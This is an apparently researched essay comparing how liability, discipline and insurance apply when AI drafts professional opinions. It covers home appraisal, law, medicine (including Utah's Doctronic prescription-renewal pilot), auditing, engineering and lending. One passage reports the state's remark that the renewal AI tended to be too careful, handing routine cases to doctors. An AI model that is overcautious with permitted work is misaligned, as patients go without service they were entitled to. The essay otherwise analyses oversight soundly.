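Appraisers may worry more about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac than about their state board. The two companies receive appraisals from all over the country and can compare them. Fannie Mae first sends the appraiser a letter describing the problem. It can also send a tip to a state agency, without making a formal referral, so that the agency can correct the appraiser's work. Freddie Mac sends educational letters and refers serious cases to state boards, its own fraud unit or both.

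The faults that Fannie Mae commonly finds include improbable distances and poor analysis of market conditions. An unchecked AI draft could easily contain either.

In an anonymous letter to the trade magazine *Working RE* (Issue 70), an appraiser wrote that many in the profession were terrified of the two main loan buyers and the federal housing department storing and mining their reports. The letter is angry, but the fear makes sense. An appraiser can keep working after a $500 fine, but one whose reports the loan buyers distrust may stop getting work from lenders. When a loan has no appraisal, the two companies have no appraiser's work to monitor.

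### Discipline over AI

So far, no published disciplinary order or judgment against an American appraiser appears to have been based on the use of AI. The closest case is an anonymous story in AppraisersBlogs' *ChatGPT Appraisal Error Sparks Ethics Debate*. A trainee had ChatGPT write a market summary and didn't proofread it, and the report went to a local bank with mistakes. When the bank threatened to complain, the trainee asked other appraisers online whether to claim to have written the summary. Making that claim would probably have been a worse violation than the mistakes.

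Boards may already have punished AI errors without knowing it, because the violation is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the text. In one case in the Alabama Real Estate Appraisers Board's *July 9 2026 Disciplinary Report* (2026), the appraiser had no support for the land value, left contractors' cost figures out of the workfile, and didn't explain the adjustments. In another, the appraiser settled by taking a 15-hour USPAP course and an exam.

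The Alabama board noted that the first appraiser was knowledgeable and knew the reasons for the adjustments but hadn't written enough of them down. A language model creates the opposite problem, a report full of well-written reasons that the appraiser never had. A board that looks mainly for missing explanations will more easily catch an appraiser who leaves reasons out than one who relies on reasons the model wrote.

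### How a claim against an appraiser works

A state board can fine an appraiser, but an injured lender or buyer who wants compensation usually has to sue. The usual claim is negligent misrepresentation, and many courts take the test for it from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The person suing has to show four things:

1. Duty: the appraiser owed them care, because they belonged to a limited group whom the appraiser meant to guide, or knew the client meant to pass the information to.
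2. Breach: the appraiser failed to use reasonable care or competence.
3. Reliance: they justifiably relied on the information.
4. Loss: relying on it cost them money.

*Sage v. Blagg Appraisal Co., Ltd*, a 2009 Arizona Court of Appeals case, illustrates all four. In 2004 a woman offered $605,200 for a house in Scottsdale. Her lender hired an appraiser, who reported 2,440 square feet of living space and a value of $620,000, and she bought the house. Eighteen months later another appraiser measured 1,871 square feet. She sued the first appraiser's company.

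The missing 569 square feet would help her prove breach, because anyone can measure a house again. Without such an error, experts tend to end up arguing over breach, since careful appraisers can disagree about value. If AI helped with the report, the court would probably want to see what the software produced and what the appraiser did to check it. *Artificial Intelligence*, Peck's article for appraisers, quotes a software maker who met a commercial appraiser who had a large ChatGPT analysis of sales and admitted to having no idea whether it was correct. Anyone who signed a report on that basis would find it hard to prove reasonable care.

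The Scottsdale buyer's contract let her cancel if the appraisal came in below the price, so she could argue that she relied on the report and that an accurate one would have stopped her from buying. The judges contrasted her with a couple in an earlier Arizona case who had agreed to pay $282,000 for a property, received an appraisal of exactly that amount, and later learned that it was worth only $245,000. The couple couldn't have relied on the appraisal because they were already bound to buy when they received it.

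Loss might have been the hardest thing for her to prove. The second appraiser valued the house at $700,000, well above what she had paid, because local prices had been rising by more than a third a year. She would have had to show that the house was worth less than $605,200 on the day she bought it. The appeals court ruled only that the first appraiser owed her a duty of care. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether he had been careless or whether she had suffered a loss.

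### Whether the appraiser owes the buyer anything

The judges decided that the Scottsdale appraiser owed the buyer a duty of care. He had a reasonable argument that he did not, because the lender was his client and his report stated that it was only for the lender's use in a mortgage transaction. But the judges reasoned that a lender has to give the borrower a copy of the appraisal on request, so the appraiser knows that the buyer may well see it, and that in practice the purchase depends on the appraisal. The appraiser also already owes the lender careful work, so a duty to the buyer requires nothing extra. The judges also cited the appraisal form that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac revised in 2005, on which the appraiser certifies that the borrower "may rely on this appraisal report."

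California's courts have ruled the other way. According to Justia's summary of *Tindell v. Murphy*, a couple bought a manufactured home for $320,000 in 2005 and couldn't refinance it four years later because it was manufactured rather than modular. They sued the seller and the appraiser, and in 2018 a state appeals court upheld the judgment for the appraiser. The couple weren't the appraisal's intended users because it was done for the lender, the law firm Fox Rothschild explains in *Cal court finds appraiser cannot be sued by borrower* (2018). Another firm, Severson & Werson, says their case was also weak because the appraisal had disclosed what kind of home it was.

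The California judges were following *Willemsen v. Mitrosilis*, a 2014 decision about vacant land. According to Justia, the buyer in that case couldn't show that the lender's appraisers had meant to influence his decision to buy. The firsttuesday Journal adds that his contract, unlike the Scottsdale buyer's, had no appraisal contingency.

That difference explains only part of the disagreement. In Arizona it was enough that the appraiser knew the lender had to share the report on request. The California judges asked whether the appraisers intended to guide the buyer, and an appraiser who works for a lender can nearly always say no. The Arizona judges cited decisions for buyers in Washington, North Carolina and Alabama, and one for the appraiser in Vermont. Whether a family that relies on a careless appraisal can sue may therefore depend on the state where they bought the house.

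The Arizona rule seems fairer, at least when the contract lets the buyer cancel over a low appraisal. The buyer often pays for the report, and the appraiser already has to do the work properly. The advantage of California's rule is that appraisers and their insurers can tell in advance who might sue them.

### When the bank's computer read the appraisal

A company that buys the loan may have a better claim than the family living in the house. After the 2008 crisis, the FDIC took over failed banks and sued some of the people it blamed for their losses. One of these suits was *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Judith Warren, et al.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In May 2006 an appraiser had valued a house in Healdsburg at $2.4 million. A local company lent the owner $1.4 million and sold the loan, in a batch with others, to IndyMac Bank. The owner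 defaulted in 2009, and the bank couldn't recover the whole debt by selling the house. The FDIC sued in 2011 on behalf of IndyMac, which had failed.

IndyMac bought only loans for less than 65% of the house's value. The appraiser valued the Healdsburg house at $2.4 million, which put the loan at 58%. The FDIC's expert thought she had overvalued it by more than half a million dollars, which would put the loan at about 74% or higher. Her own expert thought she had undervalued it by about $30,000. The experts also disagreed about whether she should have treated the property as a home, since the owner was running a bed-and-breakfast there.

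The appraiser argued that the bank couldn't have relied on her report, because the FDIC had no evidence that anyone at IndyMac had read it. The bank's computers had taken the value from a spreadsheet, calculated the ratio and accepted the loan. The judge ruled that a jury could still infer reliance, because the bank's formula used the appraiser's figure. She also ruled that the appraiser's certification, which let later buyers of the loan rely on the report, could support a claim for breach of contract.

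The judge denied both sides' requests for judgment without a trial, so the ruling didn't settle whether the appraiser was careless. But it suggests that appraisers can't escape liability merely because a computer rather than a person read their reports. Oddly, it also means that in California a bank that bought the loan in bulk without opening the appraisal may be able to sue the appraiser, while the property's buyer can't, even after reading every page.

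The lack of AI lawsuits in 2026 proves little, because lenders and regulators can sue years after an appraisal. The FDIC sued more than five years after the Healdsburg appraisal, and lenders tend to discover bad values only when borrowers default and their houses don't sell for enough to cover the loans. An invented sale in a 2025 report might not lead to a lawsuit until 2030. By then the appraiser may no longer have to keep the workfile, and without it she could have trouble proving that she checked the software's work.

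### Claims of discrimination

Homeowners who believe an appraiser undervalued their house because of their race don't have to show that the appraisal was meant to guide them. The federal Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in appraising homes and lets victims sue, but discrimination is hard to prove. Owners often get a second appraisal, but even if it is much higher, they need more evidence, such as remarks by the first appraiser or comparable sales chosen only from Black neighborhoods when closer matches were available elsewhere. This is because appraisals can differ widely without discrimination. If two appraisers make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10%, their values for a $500,000 house will differ by more than $70,000 about a third of the time.

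If a low valuation came from a tool that doesn't know the owner's race, the appraiser could blame the tool. The owner would then have to show either that the appraiser had a biased reason for accepting the valuation or that the tool gives worse results for a protected group. To show the second, the owner would need many of the tool's other valuations.

### What the insurance covers

Few appraisers could pay a large judgment themselves, so they buy errors-and-omissions insurance. A typical policy pays for a lawyer and for any settlement or damages up to a limit, after the appraiser pays a deductible. It usually excludes deliberate wrongdoing, and it can't restore a lost license. OREP, which insures more than 10,000 appraisers, advertises that its policies cover discrimination claims. It also offers members an hour with a trial lawyer if someone files a complaint against them with a regulator.

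An OREP underwriter told Peck that an appraiser who uses AI is "still on the hook, regardless of how the information was produced." Peck, OREP's president, writes that the company expects to issue more guidance as patterns of claims emerge, which suggests it hasn't yet seen many claims over AI. OREP benefits when appraisers worry about liability, but its underwriter's view of who is liable matches the Appraisal Standards Board's.

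Some insurers began excluding AI from business policies in 2025 and 2026. An exclusion in a general liability policy would hardly matter to appraisers, because that policy covers injuries and property damage, while appraisers' mistakes cause financial losses. The same exclusion in an errors-and-omissions policy could remove the cover that appraisers rely on most. Peck's article describes AI as a likely source of claims but mentions no such exclusion, which is weak evidence that appraisers are still covered. Each appraiser would have to read her own policy to be sure.

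Whether an insurance exclusion applies also depends on its wording. An exclusion for any loss connected with AI might apply even if AI only drafted one paragraph about the neighborhood. A narrower one might apply only if the appraiser passed on an AI-generated value without reviewing it.

Appraisers who are insured today could lose cover for work they have already done. Professional policies are usually "claims-made," meaning the insurer at the time of the claim pays, not the insurer at the time of the mistake. If an insurer adds an AI exclusion when an appraiser renews in 2028, she could have no cover for a report she signed in 2026. She would still owe any damages, but the lender could collect only from her own assets.

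### One loss, three sources of value

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $500,000 for a house worth $420,000. The lender accepts a value of $500,000 and lends $400,000, believing the loan is 80% of the house's value when it is about 95%. The buyer soon stops paying, with nearly all of the loan still owed. The lender forecloses, sells the house for $420,000, and has $378,000 left after costs of $42,000, so it loses about $22,000. If it had known the true value, it would have lent no more than $336,000 (80% of $420,000) and lost nothing.

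The buyer loses the $100,000 down payment, much more than the $22,000 the lender loses. Of the combined $122,000, $42,000 went on the costs of the sale and $80,000 went to the seller as overpayment. The seller keeps the $80,000 no matter how the lender arrived at the value, unless the seller lied about the house.

**A signed appraisal made with AI.** Suppose the appraiser's software proposed a comparable sale that never happened, and she didn't check it. She has to explain the value from her workfile, and the state board can discipline her, though probably with a fine or a course. The lender can sue her for the $22,000 loss, but may not, because a lawyer and an expert appraiser might cost more than the claim is worth. If the lender has sold the loan, the buyer of the loan takes the loss but may be able to make the lender buy it back. In Arizona, the homebuyer could also sue if the contract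 allowed cancellation over a low appraisal, probably for the $80,000 difference between price and value. A California homebuyer probably couldn't sue.

The result changes if a careful appraiser couldn't have found the software's error, such as basements mislabeled throughout the county's records. The appraiser might then have broken no rule and owe no damages. The lender and the homebuyer would bear their own losses and would be unlikely to recover them from the software's maker.

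**An AVM under an appraisal waiver.** The lender submits the $500,000 contract price, and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac accepts it using its own model. The company can explain how the model works, but the homebuyer has no obvious way to make it do so. The model has no license for a state board to revoke. The FHFA can examine the company's quality controls, though one bad value wouldn't prove that they were inadequate. The company takes the $22,000 loss without a lawsuit, because it has released the lender from promises about value.

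The homebuyer gets nothing from this arrangement, and suing the lender probably wouldn't help. According to the law firm Allen Matkins, a California court held in 1991 that a lender owed the borrower no duty of care over an appraisal it had prepared to protect itself. A court would probably treat a model's valuation the same way.

Suppose a careless nonbank lender makes this loan on a public website's estimate alone, which a bank couldn't properly do. The company that runs the website can explain its general method but has no information about this house beyond its records. Regulators could act against the lender under the AVM rule because it hadn't tested the model it used. The lender would struggle to recover the $22,000 from the company, which would defend the figure as an opinion. A homebuyer who had trusted the same figure would have the same problem.

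| | Signed appraisal made with AI | AVM under a waiver | Public website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains the value | The appraiser | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, if a regulator asks | The website, in general terms |
| Who may face discipline | The appraiser | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, for poor controls | The lender, for using an untested model |
| Who may owe damages | The appraiser, if careless | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
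| Who bears the $22,000 | The lender or the loan's buyer, unless one of them wins a claim | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | The lender |
| Who bears the $100,000 | The homebuyer, unless state law allows a claim | The homebuyer | The homebuyer |

The waiver deals with the lender's loss most cheaply, since nobody has to prove carelessness. Of the three, only the appraisal offers the homebuyer any prospect of compensation, and that depends on the state and the appraiser's insurance.

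An accurate appraisal before the sale closed would have helped the homebuyer much more than a lawsuit could, at least if the contract had an appraisal contingency.

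## How other professions assign responsibility for AI-written opinions

AI can now draft lawyers' briefs, doctors' prescriptions and engineers' drawings, which are also professional opinions. Whether other professions could copy the appraisers' arrangement depends on how many of the five conditions it relies on also hold for them.

1. A license to lose. A state board can act against a particular person, even if nobody lost money.
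2. A defined work product. An appraisal gives one value for one property on one date, so everyone knows what the signature covers.
3. A workfile. Someone else can retrace how the appraiser reached the value.
4. Later prices to test against. Many appraised houses sell, and a large lender can compare the prices with the values.
5. A lender that can insist on a signature. If no appraiser will sign, the loan has to wait.

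Appraisal itself meets these conditions imperfectly, since boards rarely revoke licenses and a refinanced house has no new sale price to compare with the appraisal. The license and the workfile also depend on the lender insisting on an appraisal, because a lender that accepts a waiver has no appraiser to report and no workfile to request.

### Lawyers and invented cases

American lawyers got their main guidance on AI almost two years before appraisers did, when the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024. According to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, the opinion's main themes are competence, confidentiality, communication with clients, honesty toward courts and supervision. Like Advisory Opinion 41, it applies existing duties to AI, and the license holder has to meet them.

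Lawyers using AI have had the most trouble with their duty of honesty toward courts. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York ruled on *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer using ChatGPT had relied on fabricated cases. Charlotin's public database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, held about 712 from around the world at the end of 2025, some 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. The database grew by about five decisions a day, though some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

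The total is a poor measure of how lawyers behave. It includes people who represent themselves and have no law license to lose, a group that the Stanford CIS analysis of lawyers' filings left out. The total also misses every fake citation that no judge wrote about.

Still, an invented case in a court brief is far more likely to be discovered than an invented sale in an appraisal. The opposing lawyer wants to win, so she has good reason to look up the cases cited, and she can show within minutes that one doesn't exist. A lender usually wants the loan to close, so it has less reason to check the sales in an appraisal.

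Some courts now want lawyers to certify that they have checked their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." This requirement is narrower than an appraiser's certification and should be easier to enforce. Appraisal boards could similarly have appraisers certify that they confirmed each comparable sale in the public record.

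Lawyers who use specialist software still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library also cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before writing an answer. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asks ten unrelated questions has about an 84% chance (1 − 0.83¹⁰) of getting at least one bad answer. The tools have probably improved since then, but a real case that the software describes wrongly is harder to catch than an invented one, because the lawyer has to read the case to find the error.

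Legal work outside the courtroom lacks most of this protection. No opposing lawyer challenges a letter of advice. A badly drafted contract clause may do no harm for ten years, and by the time anyone disputes a will, the client who made it is dead. Law also has no equivalent of a later sale price, because the outcome of a case doesn't reliably show how good the lawyer was. This makes damages hard to get. A client who sues over a botched lawsuit generally has to show that she would otherwise have won, so a lawyer who files fake citations in a hopeless case might be sanctioned but owe no damages.

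### A law firm built around a model

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has authorized a firm that provides its legal service through an AI system. The law firm Dechert dates the announcement to May 6, 2025. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the firm, Garfield.Law, helps a business that is owed £10,000 or less to pursue the debtor through the small claims court, with guidance at each step until the trial.

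The regulator kept the human signer, in a sense, because named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The firm must carry the same minimum insurance as all regulated firms. It must also prevent the system from proposing case law, and the system takes a step only when the client approves it. Claims are supervised more closely during the launch period.

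Keeping the model away from case law prevents it from citing invented cases, the error that has embarrassed so many American lawyers. An appraisal board could do something similar by letting a tool write the report but never suggest a comparable sale. The client's approval is a weaker safeguard. A plumber who is owed £3,000 can confirm that the customer hasn't paid, but he can't check the legal reasoning, because he came to the firm not knowing the law.

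The named solicitors will find their promise harder to keep as the firm grows. If the system produced 10,000 documents a month and a solicitor needed three minutes to read each one, the reading would take 500 hours, or about three solicitors working full-time. A firm that wants to keep its prices low will read only a sample. Its solicitors would then answer for the system much as a lender answers for an AVM, by testing it and being able to show the tests, but they could still lose their licenses.

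Small debt claims suit this arrangement because the evidence is mostly invoices and the client's possible loss is limited. A judge will look at the claim if the debtor contests it, but if the debtor never replies, the creditor can usually get judgment by default, and an error in the claim may go unnoticed by everyone except the debtor.

### Doctors who follow AI and doctors who overrule it

When a patient sues, American courts generally ask whether the doctor did what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. A doctor who follows bad advice from AI can't simply blame the software if a careful doctor would have doubted it. Rejecting good advice can also be careless, and that will become easier to argue as more doctors use the same tools. Either way, the doctor is responsible for the decision, roughly as an appraiser is.

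Malpractice insurers are less sure how liability will be divided. ProAssurance says it is contentious whether the provider, the developer or both should be liable. The Doctors Company says doctors shouldn't be liable when they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about a tool. It would also shift liability to any party that enforces a contract forbidding disclosure of an AI system's flaws. Both proposals benefit an insurer of doctors, but they also follow the distinction between errors a signer can find and errors she can't. The disclosure proposal would also make sense for AVM vendors' contracts.

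Catherman (2025) reports an insurance executive's advice that clinicians document everything they do. The patient's chart then works like an appraiser's workfile. A doctor who rejects a tool's suggestion and records why has an explanation ready.

Patients are better placed than homebuyers to recover damages. The patient is the doctor's own client, so nobody disputes that the doctor owes her a duty of care. Her loss is also usually a physical injury, so the economic loss rule doesn't protect the maker of faulty software from her claim, and the EU's new product liability directive covers the injury.

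Medicine lacks a clean test of the opinion, though, because a patient can get worse on the right drug or recover on the wrong one. A lender that sees a house valued at $500,000 sell for $420,000 at least has reason to question the appraisal. Experiments in which researchers know the right answer, such as the mammogram trials, fill part of the gap, but they test doctors in general rather than one doctor's decision.

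### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026 people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Utah has a program that lets the state set aside its own rules while a company tests a new technology, explains Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

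The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Though it is titled a draft, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with a national record of filled prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or look complicated, it passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

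Supervision loosens in three phases. Doctors review the first 250 renewals before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 soon after they do. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later changed the rule so that the first 250 are counted separately for each group of medicines.

A 5% sample will miss most rare mistakes in any one month. If the system handled 500 renewals a month and 1% were unsafe, the sample would contain 25 renewals, with about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of including an unsafe one. Pharmacists may catch some of the mistakes the sample misses, because the company has to tell them that a renewal came from AI and they can send any renewal to a doctor. They also fill part of the lender's role in an appraisal, since they expect a prescriber's name on the order.

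The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order." A licensed doctor's name goes on each prescription renewal, and the office says the licensing standards for these professionals haven't changed. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the state's licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a provider who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or other providers. The office's published list of changes to the agreement doesn't include this clause.

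In the first phase, a doctor who reviews a renewal before it goes out does more than lend a name, so the division could probably still act against a careless reviewer. Once doctors see only a sample, the promise would protect the named doctor on most renewals. That is fair to the doctor, who would otherwise be blamed for decisions they did not review, a clear example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But the patient sees a doctor's name on the label and may reasonably think it means what an appraiser's signature means.

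Patients keep their right to sue, but for at least the first four months, Doctronic's posted terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. In the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

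The office says participating companies must buy insurance against AI-related malpractice, or set aside their own money for it, before enrolling any patients. The agreement Doctronic signed calls for adequate financial resources but has no insurance clause. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it has a malpractice policy covering the AI. In practice the policy must cover the company, because nobody can sue software, and an injured patient can collect only up to the policy's limits. A company that sets aside its own money instead can pay only while it is solvent.

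Policies like this are new. An executive at Testudo, a start-up that sells insurance for generative AI and so profits from this worry, told S&P Global that underwriters are becoming concerned that they are "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand."

The system works from a record of filled prescriptions, which doesn't include laboratory results, blood pressure readings or a doctor's notes. Similarly, an automated appraisal can miss a cracked foundation that no database records. The office acknowledged in its memorandum that clinical information of this kind matters most in long-term illness, the kind of illness the pilot covers. It argued that the list of about 190 medicines leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also named kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

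The office decided to encourage patients to share their records but not require it. It pointed out that emergency rooms and busy clinics also often renew prescriptions with little information, and that by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The system should be compared with ordinary practice, just as an AVM should be compared with real appraisers and not perfect ones. But the office admitted that it lacked precise national data on how carefully clinics review renewals, so nobody knows how high a standard ordinary practice sets.

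The state set up the pilot without the agreement of its medical board. The board's head learned of it from the news, according to Perrone, and 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state in April to suspend it. The state refused, mainly because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and reminded the members that the board only advises (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It has since begun consulting a working group of board members on new proposals. Appraisers had more influence over Advisory Opinion 41, since their letters changed its wording.

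About three months in, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests the service received, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites. The low number may be partly due to caution, since the state told its medical board that the system tended to be too careful.

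Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Some of the agreement could be deference, if the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. The state's comparison is more informative. According to its slides, reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Even if one renewal in 200 caused harm, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no adverse events in 600 renewals. A patient might also not connect a later illness with a renewal.

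Utah has replaced the doctor's license with Doctronic's permission to operate, which the state can withdraw at any time and for any reason. In one respect this is a stronger penalty than revoking an appraiser's license, because it would stop all of Doctronic's AI renewals in the state at once, while other appraisers could keep using the same faulty tool after one lost a license. The penalty only works if the state is willing to use it against a project it set up itself.

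Utah may take the idea further. Its slides list a version of physician licensure among the long-term models for medical AI, with evaluated training, a monitored "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. Other states, however, are passing laws to reserve licenses for humans, according to the law firm Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Courts haven't yet decided whether a company in Doctronic's position is responsible in the way a signing doctor would be, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet," the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026).

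### Auditors and consultants

An audit of a listed company comes close to meeting all five conditions. American securities law requires the company to publish an auditor's opinion on its accounts, and the audit firm signs it. A federal oversight board inspects the firms and can fine them or bar individual partners. Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. If AI reads every invoice where a junior auditor used to read a sample, the firm still signs the opinion and has to show how it reached it.

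Auditors have no quick way to learn whether an opinion was right. Most audited companies neither collapse nor correct their accounts, so nobody goes back over the opinion. A company's later fortunes don't settle the question either, since a company with honest accounts can go bankrupt and one with false accounts can do well for years. A fault in an audit tool could therefore affect the audits of hundreds of clients before anyone noticed, unless inspectors compared working papers from many audits that used the same tool.

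Almost none of these conditions apply to consultants, even those who work for the same firms as the auditors. Nobody needs a license to advise a government department on its welfare system. No standard specifies which records the consultant must keep, and often no individual signs the report. Readers can check whether a footnote is invented, but they may never learn whether the advice was good, because the department will not also try the policy it rejected.

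The client can still write the missing conditions into the contract, such as a named author, a file of sources and a refund if references turn out to be false. A large department can get such terms. But members of the public affected by the advice aren't party to the contract, so they are in the same position as the homeowner with an undervalued house under Freddie Mac's indemnity clause.

### Engineers and the seal

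American states let only a licensed engineer seal a design, and she must have prepared it or had it under her "responsible charge," meaning direct control and personal supervision. This requirement is stricter than the one for an appraiser's signature. An engineer who seals a finished design she had no part in commits a violation even if the building is sound. If a model produces a complete set of drawings in a few minutes, she may have trouble showing that she controlled the work, and reviewing it afterward may not be enough.

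She does have a better way of checking it. Suppose a model sizes a floor beam that carries 500 pounds per foot across a 20-foot span. The greatest bending moment, the quantity that determines how strong the beam must be, is

wL² / 8 = 500 × 20² / 8 = 25,000 foot-pounds

If the model had misread the span as 15 feet, it would have designed for about 14,100 foot-pounds. The engineer can find that mistake with one line of arithmetic, which has only one correct answer. An appraiser checking a garage adjustment has to find sales and then judge them. It is harder for the engineer to notice a load that the model left out, such as snow drifting against a taller wall. This is similar to an appraiser looking for a comparable sale that isn't in the report.

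If she doesn't check, the error may stay hidden for decades. With a safety factor of 1.67, a common one for steel, the undersized beam would fail at about 23,500 foot-pounds, which is less than the full design load would produce, but floors seldom carry that much. Building departments partly make up for this by requiring a seal before work starts and often reviewing the plans. Of the five conditions, engineering is weakest on later tests, and a bad result is much worse than a lender's loss.

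### Machine output as evidence in court

An expert witness in a lawsuit does not need a license. In federal court, the judge must find that the witness is qualified and that the method is reliable, and the other side can then question the witness in front of the jury. This cross-examination is the most demanding way that any of these fields makes experts explain their opinions.

Suppose that in a bankruptcy case the creditors call an appraiser who values the debtor's house at $500,000, and the debtor offers a printout from an automated valuation model that puts it at $450,000. The debtor's lawyer can make the appraiser defend each adjustment, but the creditors have no one to question about the printout. The judge can ask for evidence that the model is accurate, but a low error rate across the county is weak evidence that its estimate for this house is right. A fair judge might require the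 debtor to bring a witness who can explain the model, its error rate on nearby sales and what information about the property it lacks, and who would answer for its estimate as an expert answers for her own opinion.

Courts have an advantage over lenders because each side has a motive to attack the other's figure. That advantage disappears when the opponent can't afford an expert or get access to the software.

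### Mortgage lending without a licensed loan officer

People who take mortgage applications and negotiate terms in the United States need a state license or a federal registration under the SAFE Act of 2008. According to *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026), an AI system doing the same work needs neither, although regulators still look for a responsible person, including under other laws. A lender could therefore replace licensed loan officers with software, which would leave regulators with fewer licenses to revoke.

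The lender could still be held responsible. *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You* (Barilone, 2026) argues that the mortgage servicer, the company that collects payments and manages the loan, remains responsible for errors by AI. The mortgage bankers' trade association also backs human oversight, according to *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders* (Wolak, 2026). The industry has reason to prefer this arrangement to a licensing rule for software, but the arrangement has some force because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac examine loans after buying them and can make the lender buy back a bad one.

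Lending can work without a license in this case because a solvent institution remains liable and someone else inspects the product. A person who asks a chatbot for advice on a contract or a rash has neither protection.

### The fields side by side

| Field | Who signs | Who can face discipline | Who pays for a careless error | Do errors come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home appraisal with AI | The appraiser | The appraiser | The appraiser or her insurer | Often only after a default |
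| Brief filed in a US court | The lawyer | The lawyer | The lawyer or an insurer, if the client can prove a loss | Invented cases quickly, poor judgment seldom |
| Garfield.Law | Named solicitors answer for all output | The solicitors and the firm | The firm or its insurer | If the debtor defends the claim |
| Doctor using AI | The doctor | The doctor | The doctor, the hospital or their insurers | Sometimes, as illness can hide them |
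| Utah AI renewals | A named doctor | The company, which can lose its permission, and probably a doctor who reviews carelessly | The company or its insurer | Through reviews, pharmacists and complaints |
| Audit of a listed company | The audit firm | The firm and its partners | The firm or its insurer | Usually only after a correction or collapse |
| Consulting report | Often no individual | Usually nobody | The firm, as far as the contract says | If a reader checks the sources |
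| Engineering design | The engineer | The engineer | The engineer, her firm or their insurers | By recalculation, or perhaps decades later |
| Machine output in court without an expert | Nobody | Usually nobody | Usually nobody, so the losing side bears it | If the other side can test the system |
| AI loan officer | No licensed individual | The lender | The lender | Through examiners and loan buyers |
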